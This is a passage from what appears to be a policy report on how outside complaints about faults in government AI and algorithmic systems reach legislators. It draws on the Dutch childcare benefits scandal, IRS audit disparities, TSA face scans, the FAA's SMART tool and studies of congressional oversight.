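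The public files can confirm that an agency uses a model, but they can't rule it out. They cover almost nothing at the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, which don't have to list their AI uses.

Contract data can fill some of the gaps. The 2024 inventory had a field for each contract's identification number, which a reporter could look up in federal spending records. The 2025 inventory has a field for the vendor's name instead, so she now has to search those records by company and guess which contract matches. If the agency bought the model through a reseller, the contract may name only the reseller. Spending totals won't show every large deployment either, because Anthropic offered Claude to agencies for $1 a year.

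She will usually need the agency's internal records to find out about the version, the settings and the human checks. Anyone can request these records under the Freedom of Information Act, though the agency may withhold trade secrets and some law enforcement details. A useful request would ask for the impact assessment, the monitoring results and the instructions the agency gave the model. It would also ask for records of every version used since a certain date, because the current version may not be the one that wrote the faulty letters.

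## What happened when outsiders reported faults in government systems?

Most people who report a fault never see the agency's internal records. Some have succeeded anyway, though it can take years. Dutch families complained about their childcare benefits for more than six years before the government resigned over how it had treated them. In the United States, a small group of researchers got the tax agency to announce, within eight months, changes to its audits. Two newer American warnings, about face scans at airports and an AI tool for air traffic, reached members of Congress, but both systems have since expanded.

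### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax office pays part of many families' childcare costs. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of mistakes or fraud, and staff checked those with the highest scores. A parent who had missed a small payment or lacked a document might have to return the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

In 2014 the office stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one childminding business in Eindhoven, because it suspected the business of fraud. The families noticed immediately, and many complained or appealed. They knew who had stopped the money, so the first three of the five steps, from noticing a fault to tying it to an agency, were quick. The fourth took years, because hardly anyone with power believed them. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, was married to the owner of the childminding business. She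 was right, but anyone who ignored reports from interested parties would have ignored hers.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of the tax office's own legal advisers, wrote in a memo that the office had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, an official whom parliament appoints to investigate complaints, published a critical report on 232 of the families, but the office still did not compensate them.

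From 2018, reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL kept the story in the news, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt from a governing party and Renske Leijten from the opposition, kept demanding documents. The junior finance minister resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the families had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government offered each affected family €30,000. The whole government resigned on January 15, 2021. By then officials were counting victims in the tens of thousands, and the 300 families who first complained were a small fraction of them.

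Many parents complained, but they got nowhere until a few persistent professionals took up their complaints. Parents could see that their money had stopped but not that a model was scoring risk, so their complaints revealed only the harm. The Dutch data protection regulator did not report until July 2020 that the model had treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The Eindhoven case had begun with an investigation of the childminding business, so the model probably didn't single out the first families to complain.

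A second parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2024 and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. Families were still waiting for compensation in 2025.

### Tax audits of Black Americans

Taxpayers themselves could hardly have discovered the fault in the American case. US tax returns don't record race, and a Black taxpayer who is audited can't tell whether a white neighbour with the same return would have been audited too.

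In late January 2023, seven researchers from several universities and the Treasury published a study of about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. They estimated each taxpayer's race from their name and neighbourhood. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Much of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers.

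The researchers found no sign that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used race to choose whom to audit. They traced the gap in audit rates largely to what the agency was looking for. Suppose one tax return has a 60% chance of containing a $2,000 mistake and another has a 20% chance of containing a $50,000 mistake. An agency that wants to find mistakes as often as possible will audit the first, while one that wants to recover the most money will audit the second, which is worth $10,000 on average against $1,200. The IRS's methods tended to select returns like the first, particularly where someone had wrongly claimed a credit, and this increased the audit rate for Black taxpayers.

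The Senate Finance Committee acted quickly, and in mid-February it questioned Daniel Werfel, the nominee to run the IRS, who promised to look into the matter. On May 15 Werfel wrote to Ron Wyden, the committee's chair, that the agency's own initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may be audited at higher rates. In September he told Wyden that the IRS would substantially reduce its audits by mail of people who claimed this credit or certain other credits, and would change how it selected returns.

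This alarm came from a few experts who were only partly outsiders. Two worked at the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, and the study relied on confidential tax data. The IRS could therefore check the finding unusually easily by repeating the analysis on its own files. The Senate was also considering a nominee who needed its votes. Few people who report an AI flaw will have either advantage.

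The remedy took more than four years if counted from April 2019, when ProPublica published estimates by Kim Bloomquist, a former IRS economist. The estimates showed that the five counties with the highest audit rates were all mostly Black and in the rural South. This was consistent with the later study, but county-level estimates couldn't show that race affected which individuals were audited.

The study may also be harder to repeat now. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a 2021 order that required agencies to look for barriers facing racial minorities and other groups.

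### Travellers and airport face scans

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) photographs passengers at airport checkpoints and compares each photo with the passenger's ID. According to The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns*, the agency says that the scans are optional and that it deletes the photos except in limited cases.

The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI, doubted that the scans were optional in practice. In 2023 it began asking travellers to fill in a "scorecard" about their experience. This is the closest of the four cases to a crowdsourced flaw report. But most of the scorecards describe missing signs and unhelpful officers. They contain little information about whether the software matched faces correctly, and a third of the people who thought they might have been scanned didn't know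 whether the scan had worked.

Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025), in *Comply to Fly?*, analysed 420 responses about 91 airports, covering flights from March 2024 to June 2025. Of the 237 people who had asked to opt out of the scan, 195 succeeded, 29 failed and the rest weren't sure. Another 83 said they hadn't asked because they didn't know they could. Twenty-three people reported that officers had told them something false, for example that the scan was compulsory.

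Hardly any of this reached TSA through its own complaints system. The agency identified only 97 complaints about face recognition between May 2023 and February 2024. It receives about 2,000 reports a day on all subjects, so roughly one in 6,000 concerned face recognition. A legislator who relied on these figures would have thought that almost nobody objected, but the complaint form had no category for face recognition.

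The League's figures have the opposite problem. It recruited people through its website, newsletters and social media, and its campaign told them that they could opt out. More than half of its respondents had asked to do so, which is surely far above the share of ordinary passengers. A simple formula shows how much this could distort the results:

true odds = odds among respondents / k

The survey can't show how common bad treatment is, because badly treated travellers may have been more likely to respond. Of the 192 respondents who described how officers treated them, 130 (68%) reported bad treatment. If badly treated travellers were ten times as likely to respond as others, the true share of travellers treated badly would be 17%. If they were 50 times as likely, it would be 4%.

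Self-selection makes some of the survey's findings nearly useless, but another result is much more robust to it. Only four of the 420 respondents said an officer had told them aloud that they could decline. The other 416 outnumber them 104 to 1, so even if travellers who weren't told were 100 times as likely to respond, officers would still have failed to tell about half of all travellers.

Some senators were worried before most of these responses arrived, and a group of them wrote to TSA in 2023, when it was scanning faces at only 16 airports. In May 2024 a coalition of advocacy groups called for a pause, and EPIC's *Coalition Letter on Pausing TSA use of FRT* (2024) included the League's photograph of an opt-out sign hidden behind barriers at Boston's airport. That November, 12 senators asked the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security to investigate. They wrote that their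 offices had heard many accounts of officers becoming belligerent when travellers declined a scan. The signatories were seven Democrats and five Republicans, according to Government Executive (2025).

Inspector General Cuffari announced an audit in January 2025. He told the senators that the information they had sent "aided our review process" (Cuffari, 2025). A public summary followed on September 15, 2026, 22 months after the senators' request.

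The audit's most concrete public finding was that the company that supplies the checkpoint machines could extract images of passports and driving licences without TSA's knowledge, according to Kimery (2026) in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access*. Bureaucracy Times' *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026) adds that TSA had no log of when data left the system. The agency agreed to three recommendations, but one was still open. The detailed findings are classified, according to Cope and Ladun (2026) in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding*. Complaints about one problem therefore helped to start an audit that found a different and possibly more serious one, which travellers had no way of seeing.

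The travellers' own complaints have led to much less. TSA was scanning faces at more than 250 airports by May 2025. In September 2026 it was adding automatic gates that recognise faces (Liang, 2026, *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel*). A bill that would require an alternative to the scan at every checkpoint has supporters in both parties, but Bureaucracy Times reported that month that it was stuck in committee. Other lawmakers had just revived a broader bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit permission from Congress to use such systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

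An official watchdog has had little more success. In May 2025, the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, published their own critical report on the scans. President Trump had fired three of the board's members that January, leaving only one. Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform* said it was unclear whether TSA's leaders had accepted the report's findings.

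Outsiders correctly reported that TSA officers rarely mention the right to decline, but the report has changed almost nothing. In addition, 233 of the 420 respondents said they hadn't seen any of the opt-out signs that TSA might cite in reply.

### How a survey became a government statistic

The League's survey results were also exaggerated, mostly by people who repeated them. The 99% figure describes volunteers who filled in a form, but Fight for the Future's *STOP THE SPREAD OF FACIAL RECOGNITION AT AIRPORTS* changed it to "99% of travelers". The League's own report used almost the same words in one place, so the campaigners may have copied the mistake.

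A second figure had a different meaning in Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025), which quoted the League's founder, Joy Buolamwini, as saying that 74% of those surveyed didn't know they could opt out. In the report, 74% is the share who didn't receive clear information about the scans at the airport. Only 95 people, or 23%, mentioned being unaware that they could opt out. Many of the others had presumably learned about the option from the League.

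The strangest error concerns the 1% whom officers did tell. In September 2026 an online guide to travellers' rights attributed this figure to the Department of Homeland Security's "own November 2024 analysis". Van der Velde (2026), in *TSA's face scan is two programs*, traced it to the League, a campaign group, which had based it on four people's answers. Within about a year of those answers, the guide was presenting them as an official admission. It also gave the number of airports for the wrong face recognition programme.

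All these pages depend on the same 420 volunteers, so a legislator's assistant should count them as one source. An agency could use the exaggerations to discredit the original survey, including the parts that were right.

### An AI tool for air traffic

On September 21, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched SMART, a tool that combines about 200 data streams to predict congestion and recommend changes to flight schedules. It started at three airports around Washington, where a midair collision had killed 67 people in January 2025.

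This alarm came from a few people who knew the work. Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) and other House Democrats wrote to the FAA on October 9 that "several sources" had told them about poor preparation. Frontline safety workers had learned of the launch a few days in advance or not at all. The letter also cited a *Politico* article from three days before the launch, in which airline officials doubted that the tool was ready.

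The sources hadn't shown that SMART had made a mistake. The lawmakers complained that they had seen no evidence that it was safe. They asked the FAA to pause the tool and answer a long list of questions by October 19. One question was whether the FAA had classified SMART as high-impact AI, since the White House budget office's rules put traffic control systems in that category. The lawmakers wanted to see the tests and the impact assessment if it had, or the written reason if it hadn't.

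On the day the tool launched, Don Beyer, a Democrat from northern Virginia, had called for its suspension. He then spoke to Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, and said the conversation had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). A week later Beyer helped lead the letter anyway. This seems sensible, because an agency head could be reassuring even if the agency's tool were unsafe.

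On October 13, most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked GAO to investigate (Wilkinson, 2026, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). They worried that the tool might interfere with controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, had said at the launch that a human would always manage the airspace and that SMART only provided better information. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that software will direct planes by itself, but a weaker one to the fear, raised in the October 9 letter, that tired controllers will accept bad advice.

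Instead of pausing, the FAA extended SMART on November 10, 50 days after the launch, to all 22 centres that control traffic between airports. The October letter was written on the understanding that a 90-day evaluation would come first. But Representative Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026) describes the plan as an expansion within 90 days, so it isn't clear that the FAA broke a promise.

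The FAA did publish results showing that by November 10 the tool had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, according to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. These figures measure efficiency and provide very little evidence about safety. Even if all 180 reroutes had gone perfectly, the true rate of dangerous ones could plausibly be as high as one in 60. That would be far too high for aviation, where serious accidents are extremely rare. The FAA may well have better evidence from simulations or tests, which the lawmakers had asked to see.

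Three days after the expansion, a failure at the FAA stopped flights across the country for nearly five hours. The FAA blamed a telecommunications fault and ruled out SMART, the new tool, because it doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. If the FAA is right, anyone who blamed SMART raised a false alarm, though the timing made the suspicion natural. The episode shows how easily people can blame the wrong system for a real failure, especially when the agency has published so little about the one they suspect.

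On November 24 a group of 24 House Democrats wrote again. They had still received no "substantive information" showing that the FAA had validated SMART before expanding it. They mentioned both the shutdown and reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. They asked for a reply by November 30. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

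Even if SMART turns out to be safe and the workers and airlines were wrong to worry, it was reasonable to ask for the test results because a mistake could kill many people.

### How long did each case take?

The table starts each clock at the first alarm described above, apart from the 2019 figures on audits by county.

| Case | Who raised the alarm | First alarm | Legislators took it up | Result so far | Time taken |
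|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Hundreds of families, then a few professionals | 2014 | 2018 | Offer of compensation in December 2020 | About six years |
| US tax audits | Seven researchers | January 2023 | February 2023 | Cut in audits announced in September 2023 | Under eight months |
| Airport face scans | Hundreds of travellers, organised by a campaign group | 2023 | 2023 | Critical audit in September 2026, but more scans | About three years, with no remedy for the original complaints |
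| Air traffic tool | A few workers and airline officials | September 2026 | September 2026 | Nationwide expansion in November 2026 | Over two months, with no pause |

Legislators were slow to respond only in the Dutch case. In each of the other three, at least one responded within months, and Beyer did so in less than a day. In the two unresolved cases, the process reached the fourth step but went no further because the agency carried on.

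The tax researchers may have got results quickly because they had a measurement the IRS could reproduce. Expertise alone does not explain the difference, since the aviation workers and airline officials were experts too, and the FAA expanded the tool anyway. The aviation sources had no access to the FAA's tests and could say only that preparation had been poor. The IRS could also fix much of its problem by doing fewer audits, whereas TSA and the FAA would have had to hold back programmes that their leaders wanted to expand.

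None of the four cases seems to have started with a technical report about a flaw in a commercial AI model, the kind of report that current flaw-reporting systems mainly handle. The cases are therefore only indirect evidence of what would happen after such a report.

### Alarms that left no record

The four cases are also a poor sample of alarms. They became known because journalists, researchers or legislators took an interest in them. Many other people must have complained about a government system, received a standard reply and given up.

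Alarms can look far more effective than they are if people write about successes more often than failures. Suppose outsiders raise 1,000 correct alarms, agencies fix 50 of the faults, and somebody writes about 80% of the successes and 2% of the failures. The public record will then contain 40 successes and 19 failures. Someone who read all of it would think that about two in three alarms succeed, when the true figure is one in 20.

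The Dutch case could easily have been a failure too. If the reporters and members of parliament had given up in 2018, the main public record of the case would have been an ombudsman's report about 232 families. Few people outside the Netherlands would have heard of the case, and it would probably not appear in any discussion of AI, because nobody had yet shown what the model did.

Selection also makes it hard to tell why some alarms succeed. Journalists helped in the Dutch case, but they may have helped just as much in dozens of cases that failed. To find out, a researcher would need to compare the successes with similar failures, which are missing from the record.

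Mistaken alarms also tend to go unrecorded. When an agency shows a complainant that she misread her letter, neither of them has much reason to publicise it. The suspicion about SMART is on record mainly because the shutdown disrupted journeys for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. So published cases can't show what share of alarms is false, and a legislator who learned only from famous scandals would probably believe too many alarms.

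Recent alarms are also hard to judge because they haven't had time to succeed. Three years after the Eindhoven families lost their benefits, their complaints looked like a failure. The travellers' complaints are about as old now, and the alarm over SMART is much newer. It is too early to count either as a failure, but leaving out every unfinished case would remove the slowest ones and make the average delay look too short.

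A better study would follow every alarm on a list compiled before anyone knew the outcomes. The 97 complaints that TSA identified would be a good place to start. A researcher with access to the files could check how many people received a useful answer, how many complaints reached a member of Congress, and whether any airport changed its signs or retrained its officers. GAO or a committee could do the same with every complaint about AI that an agency received in a given month.

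## What do legislators do after an alarm?

A legislator who takes an alarm seriously can write to the agency, hold a hearing, request an audit, attach a condition to the agency's funding or change the law. Most often she contacts the agency directly, because a letter takes little effort and any member can send one. Studies of the US Congress suggest that letters and hearings change what agencies do, but hearings have made little difference to at least one very large problem.

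### Five responses and what they cost

| Response | Who can start it | Cost to the legislator | What the agency then has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | A few hours of staff time | Nothing |
| Hearing | Usually the committee's chair | Days of preparation, and time that another subject could have had | Send witnesses, if the committee issues a subpoena |
| Audit request | Any member | Little work, but often a wait of a year or more | Answer the auditors' questions |
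| Budget condition | A majority in both chambers, normally with the president's agreement | Bargaining over a spending bill | Meet the condition or lose the money |
| Statute | The same majority | Months or years of work that may come to nothing | Obey the new law |

A hearing has more legal force than a letter. Feinstein explains that committees can compel witnesses to testify, and that witnesses who knowingly lie about something important can be prosecuted even if they weren't under oath. Agencies also dislike public criticism. One committee's chief oversight counsel said in an interview for *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) that "when we yell at the [agency], it actually does matter".

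An agency can learn from how much effort a legislator puts into a response, just as a legislator can learn from how much effort a reporter puts into a report. Hall and Miler argue in *What Happens After the Alarm?* that a response requiring substantial effort shows how hard a legislator is prepared to fight. An agency can probably ignore a two-line letter, but would be less wise to ignore a member who sends six pages of detailed objections and repeats them at a hearing.

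Legislators may get little credit for answering an alarm. McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that legislators could claim this credit, but Hall and Miler point out that voters may credit the agency when its decisions improve. A legislator has more to gain when an organised group is watching and will tell its members what she did, so an alarm from a large veterans' association offers her more than the same alarm from a lone researcher.

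### Who contacts agencies?

Many agencies keep a log of the letters and calls they receive from Congress. Lowande (2018), in *Who Polices the Administrative State?*, used the logs of 16 agencies to test whether members mostly scrutinize agencies whose politics they dislike. The logs covered about 50,000 contacts between 2007 and 2011, during which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush and new appointees moved many agencies to the left.

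Republicans did not begin to contact such agencies more often, nor did Democrats begin to contact them less often. We would expect both changes if politics drove these contacts. A member had about a 36% chance of contacting a given agency during a two-year Congress, and a typical increase in political distance had roughly zero effect on that chance. Committee roles and narrow district interests mattered much more. *Who polices the administrative state?*, Lowande's LegBranch piece for general readers, also lists poor programme performance as a cause of contact.

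Public investigations are much more political. The same article cites Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler's finding that between 1898 and 2014 there were 44 more days of investigations when the president's opponents controlled the House. Lowande suspects that a quiet letter gives members no audience to perform for. If so, someone who needs help from the president's own party may do better to ask for a letter first and a hearing later. For example, the senators who asked for an audit of airport face scans came from both parties.

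### Lobbyists help to write the questions

Legislators who want to respond often lack the time and knowledge to do it well. Hall and Miler studied how lobbyists make up for this in a dispute over air pollution. In late 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed stricter limits on smog and soot, which health and environmental groups supported and much of industry opposed. Hall and Miler counted the arguments that the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee made for and against the proposal, in letters to the agency and at five hearings. They also asked 15 of the main lobbyists how often they had contacted each member.

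The lobbyists spent most of their effort on legislators who already agreed with them. Industry lobbyists contacted their allies over three times as often as undecided members and almost six times as often as opponents. This pattern is easier to explain if lobbyists were mainly providing free labour than if they were trying to change minds. They explained research, analysed data and drafted questions for hearings. One described "panic calls" from staff who had a hearing coming up and needed questions for their boss to ask.

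The help seems to have made a difference. Hall and Miler estimate that a typical environmentally minded member would make about one argument for the new limits if health and environmental groups never contacted her, and almost four if they contacted her 30 times. On the other side, they estimate that 30 contacts raised the number of arguments from about 2.5 to four, and 80 contacts raised it by about 10.

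Business groups had the advantage because they could afford more of this work. They made about twice as many contacts as the health and environmental groups. Nine members had at least 30 contacts with business groups, while only one had more than 30 with the health and environmental groups. Industry's campaign donations, by contrast, had no clear effect on how much members intervened.

This was a single, unusually prominent case. Lobbyists might also have targeted members who would have been active anyway, although Hall and Miler tested for this and found no sign that it explained their results. Even a well-supported intervention can fail. Industry reportedly spent more than $40 million on lobbying, but President Clinton approved the new limits in June 1997.

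A flaw report about an agency's AI could set off the same kind of contest. If a researcher shows that a benefits model loses evidence, the vendor can pay people to tell friendly legislators that the test was unfair. The charity that represents claimants may have one policy officer, who also covers housing and pensions. A legislator who sides with the claimants may then achieve little because nobody has had time to prepare her questions.

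### Do agencies change what they do?

One study suggests that a legislator's request can change an agency's decision in an individual case. *Legislators as Lobbyists* (Ritchie and You, 2019) compared members' contacts with the US Department of Labor against the department's decisions on trade and redistributive policies. The department was more likely to reverse an earlier decision when a legislator asked it to, although members may have chosen to support the stronger cases.

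In a much larger study of hearings, Feinstein collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from 1991 to 2012. They came from inspectors general, GAO and the editorial pages of two newspapers. Feinstein then checked whether Congress held a hearing on the same agency and subject within a year, and whether the criticism came up again in the year after that.

A simple comparison would mislead because some problems are much easier to fix than others. Feinstein illustrates this with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency. Congress gave it new duties in 2000, after Firestone tyre failures killed over 100 people. An inspector general's report in January 2002 criticised its progress on four points.

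| | Legislators raised it at a hearing | Legislators did not raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency fixed it | An overdue system for spotting defects | No peer review of recall decisions |
| Agency did not fix it | An overdue rule on tyre pressure warnings | Cost overruns |

Peer review did not require a hearing because the agency could easily have a few analysts check each other's work. The tyre pressure rule was still unfinished more than two years after the hearing, partly because a court had struck down the agency's first version.

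To make a fairer comparison, Feinstein matched each problem that led to a hearing with a similar one that didn't, on the same subject and from the same two-year Congress. He also accounted for press attention, the type of agency and the politics of those involved. Problems that led to a hearing were 18.5% less likely to come up again. In an average year, critics raised 656 problems, and 239 of them continued or returned the next year. Feinstein estimates that hearings kept another 47 from doing so.

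These figures show whether critics mentioned a problem again, which is an imperfect measure of whether the agency solved it. An inspector general may have moved on to something else. Feinstein also matched problems by broad subject, such as information technology, so a second criticism could concern a different fault.

### A large problem that hearings barely reduced

Ban and Hill measured results in money, using improper payments, which are payments an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. These totaled $247 billion in fiscal year 2022. They are well suited to testing oversight because both parties want fewer of them, and agencies estimate the amounts by auditing samples of past payments.

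Ban and Hill compared agencies whose officials testified at hearings on improper payments with agencies whose officials did not, using data from fiscal years 2000 to 2021. After a hearing, an agency's improper payment rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year relative to the others, and the rate for individual programmes fell by about 0.17 points a year. But the average rate across programmes rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, even though Congress had held scores of hearings and passed five laws on the subject.

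Hearings can hold down the rate at some agencies even while the average rises. Suppose the rate goes from 5% to 7% at an agency that nobody questions, and from 5% to 6.5% at one whose officials testified five years ago. The hearing may have prevented half a percentage point of the increase, but an observer would see only that both agencies got worse.

In the year of the hearing, the agency's rate seemed to go up, though this estimate is very uncertain. Ban and Hill think officials looked harder for mistakes and found more. An agency that has just testified about its AI might also report more faults the following year. If legislators punished it for this, other agencies would learn not to look for faults.

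The size of the effect depends on the statistical method. When Ban and Hill estimated a single average drop after a hearing, instead of a steady yearly decline, they found a substantial improvement of about 1.5 points. Another method, designed to avoid comparisons with agencies that had already had a hearing, showed no clear effect. The main method counts the years since an agency's latest hearing, so a second hearing awkwardly resets the predicted improvement to zero.

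Other tools did no better. Ban and Hill found no clear effect from 75 reports in which the House committee that writes spending bills mentioned improper payments. The average improper payment rate fell from around 5% to around 3.75% between fiscal years 2009 and 2013, after a presidential order and a new law, but later rose again. Members rarely wrote letters on the subject, and only 80 of 34,419 recorded contacts with 11 agencies concerned payment problems, perhaps because no particular district suffers from them.

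### Why the results differ

The studies' results seem further apart than they are, partly because they use different scales. A fall of 0.17 points a year would total 0.85 points after five years if it lasted that long, which is about 14% of the 5.9% average. The alternative estimate of 1.5 points would be about 25%. Feinstein's 18.5% lies between the two, although it measures how often problems return, not how large they are.

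The remaining differences probably depend largely on what legislators asked for. An official at the Labor Department can reverse one decision in an afternoon, but reducing improper payments across a health programme takes new software, training and better records from thousands of doctors. The same is likely true of AI. A member's letter may restore one claimant's benefits but leave the model that rejected her claim unchanged, unless the member also asks how many other claims it affected.

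A small effect can also be worth having. Ban and Hill estimate that a programme paying out $10 billion a year would make $17 million less in improper payments in the first year after a hearing. Agencies eventually recover about half of such payments anyway, but the remaining $8.5 million or so is still far more than a hearing is likely to cost. Ban and Hill are right that hearings have not solved the problem, but that is not a reason for Congress to hold fewer of them.

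Neither study shows how agencies respond to alarms from outsiders. Official auditors identified most of the problems in Feinstein's study, and the payment figures came from the agencies' own audits, so an agency could hardly deny them. An agency can more easily dispute a stranger's report about a commercial model. However, both studies measure only what changes after a hearing, so they would miss any improvement that agencies made for fear of one.

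### Leaving it to someone else

Hearings can help only if legislators hold them, and legislators are tempted to leave oversight to others, a problem that *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) examines. This temptation affects alarms as well as patrols, because answering an alarm also takes time.

Suppose two committees share their findings, and each would gain $100,000 from knowing whether an agency's AI is faulty. An investigation costs $20,000 and has a 70% chance of finding the answer. If one committee investigates, a second investigation helps only if the first fails and the second succeeds, which has a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7). The second investigation is therefore worth $21,000 to the committee that runs it, $1,000 more than it costs. Both committees investigate, and the chance that at least one finds the answer is 91%.

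Now suppose that better tools raise each investigation's chance of success to 75%. The chance that a second investigation succeeds where the first fails is then 0.25 × 0.75, or just under 19%. The second investigation is therefore worth less than $19,000 to the committee paying for it, so only one committee investigates. The better tools thus lower the chance of an answer from 91% to 75%, even though a second investigation would have been worth about $37,500 to the two committees together.

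A legislator is more willing to follow up on an alarm when she doesn't have to share the credit, such as favourable news coverage. Someone reporting a serious flaw may therefore do better to go to one well-placed member of Congress than to all 535, each of whom can assume that another will deal with it.

Legislators are most tempted to wait when a fault does a little harm everywhere. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 4,350 claims, spread evenly over the 435 House districts, and 1.4% of the victims complain to their representative, the same share of wronged workers who told a government agency in the survey by Weil and colleagues. The resulting 60 or so complaints would go to nearly as many different offices. Almost all of those offices would see a single unlucky constituent and have no reason to suspect the model.

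Some committees also stay silent on purpose. Feinstein argues that a hearing works partly because it carries a threat of legislation, but the committee can't control what the full chamber does once the subject is in the news. A committee that likes AI fraud detection might ignore a report of wrongful accusations because it fears that the full House would ban such systems. In Feinstein's data, committees whose views were far from those of the full chamber were less likely to hold hearings.

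Feinstein would therefore let several committees oversee the same agency, so that one unwilling committee can't block a hearing. In Gailmard's model, however, each committee may then wait for the others to act. Both could be right, since overlapping committees are useful when the usual one doesn't want to investigate, but may do harm when all of them are willing and each would rather another did the work. A possible compromise is to give one committee the main responsibility for an agency's AI and let a second step in if the first has done nothing after, say, 60 days.

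### When the minority asks

Some members are eager to investigate but have no power to do so. On October 29, 2026, two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump about the use of AI chatbots to inform military operations. They were the ranking members (the most senior members from the minority party) of the judiciary and government oversight committees.

The alarm came from news reports that Trump had spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company, and had asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president. The two Democrats also mentioned a US strike that killed 123 children at an Iranian school, and the military's preparations to intercept a ship it had misidentified. They wrote that if the strike resulted from a chatbot's bad advice, they had a right to know.

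Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that two House members asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11. The briefing was to cover the White House's contracts with AI vendors, its security measures, any past incidents that had raised concerns, and its rules for keeping records of chatbot prompts and responses. The requests were sensible, because without records of these exchanges nobody could later establish whether a chatbot had influenced a decision.

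Raskin and Garcia could set a deadline but not enforce it. Feinstein notes that minority members have no formal right to hold hearings or issue subpoenas. They can question witnesses at hearings the chair calls, and in the House they can also call their own witnesses if a majority of the minority members agree. But a chair from the president's party has little reason to call a hearing that might embarrass the president. The House Democrats who questioned the FAA's air traffic tool had the same difficulty.

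A letter from the minority can still be worth sending. It puts the question on record, and congressional offices sometimes pass their letters to journalists, hoping for a story. A ranking member may also become chair after the next election and gain the power to issue subpoenas, so an agency that ignores her takes a small risk.

### What a flaw report needs

The standard flaw report contains what a developer needs to repair a model, but legislators need different information. Someone who reports a flaw and also supplies that information does some of the work lobbyists did in the clean-air case.

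| What helps a developer | What helps a legislator |
|---|---|
| The model and its version | The agency that uses it, and for which decisions |
| How often the flaw appears in tests | Roughly how many people it affects, and in which districts |
| The policy that the output violates | The agency's legal duty, and the committee that oversees it |
| Steps to reproduce the flaw | A question that the agency can answer with a number |

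The evidence is strongest for choosing the right committee. Committee roles drove contacts in Lowande's data, and in the clean-air case members of the relevant subcommittees made more arguments than other members. The evidence on constituents is more mixed, though Lowande found that district interests mattered a lot. In the clean-air case, opponents of the new limits argued less if their districts were badly polluted, but supporters from such districts did not argue more. The number of manufacturing jobs in a district made no clear difference. No published study appears to have tested whether adding committee or constituent information to an AI flaw report makes legislators more likely to act.

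A reporter who can't name the agency can still suggest a question that helps identify it. For instance, a committee could ask every agency it oversees whether that agency has used a particular version of a model to summarise medical files since January.

If the reporter does know the agency, the question should be hard to answer with a general statement. An official can answer "Is your AI safe?" by describing the agency's commitment to safety. A better question would be "How many disability claims did you reject between March and June after this model summarised a file with handwritten notes, and how many of those files has a person since reread?" If the agency doesn't know, it would have to admit that it hadn't checked.

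The legislator should also ask when to expect results. At a 2016 hearing on improper payments, the subcommittee's chair, Mark Meadows, lost patience with a health department official who blamed others for the problem. Meadows asked for specifics on "what we're going to do different between now and next year". A legislator who asks this about a faulty model can call the same official back a year later and compare the numbers.

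## What do direct audits find that reports miss?

Official auditors identified most of the problems covered in Feinstein's study of hearings. They can demand an agency's records, question its staff and examine a system that has never produced a complaint. Recent audits of government AI have mostly found missing safeguards and missing paperwork, which outsiders would have struggled to discover. However, auditors cover very few systems, often take more than a year, and may have little to report if an agency doesn't cooperate.

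### How an audit works

Members of Congress can ask GAO to audit a particular AI system, while inspectors general mostly choose for themselves which systems to audit. *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) notes that the usual measures of an inspector general's performance are arrests, indictments, savings and recovered money. An inspector general may therefore have more reason to examine a fraud model that misses fraudsters than one that flags honest claimants.

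The auditors then need a standard to judge the system by. American auditors can use the seven duties for high-impact AI. The Dutch government had no such list, so the Netherlands Court of Audit, GAO's Dutch counterpart, wrote its own and tried it out in 2021, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*.

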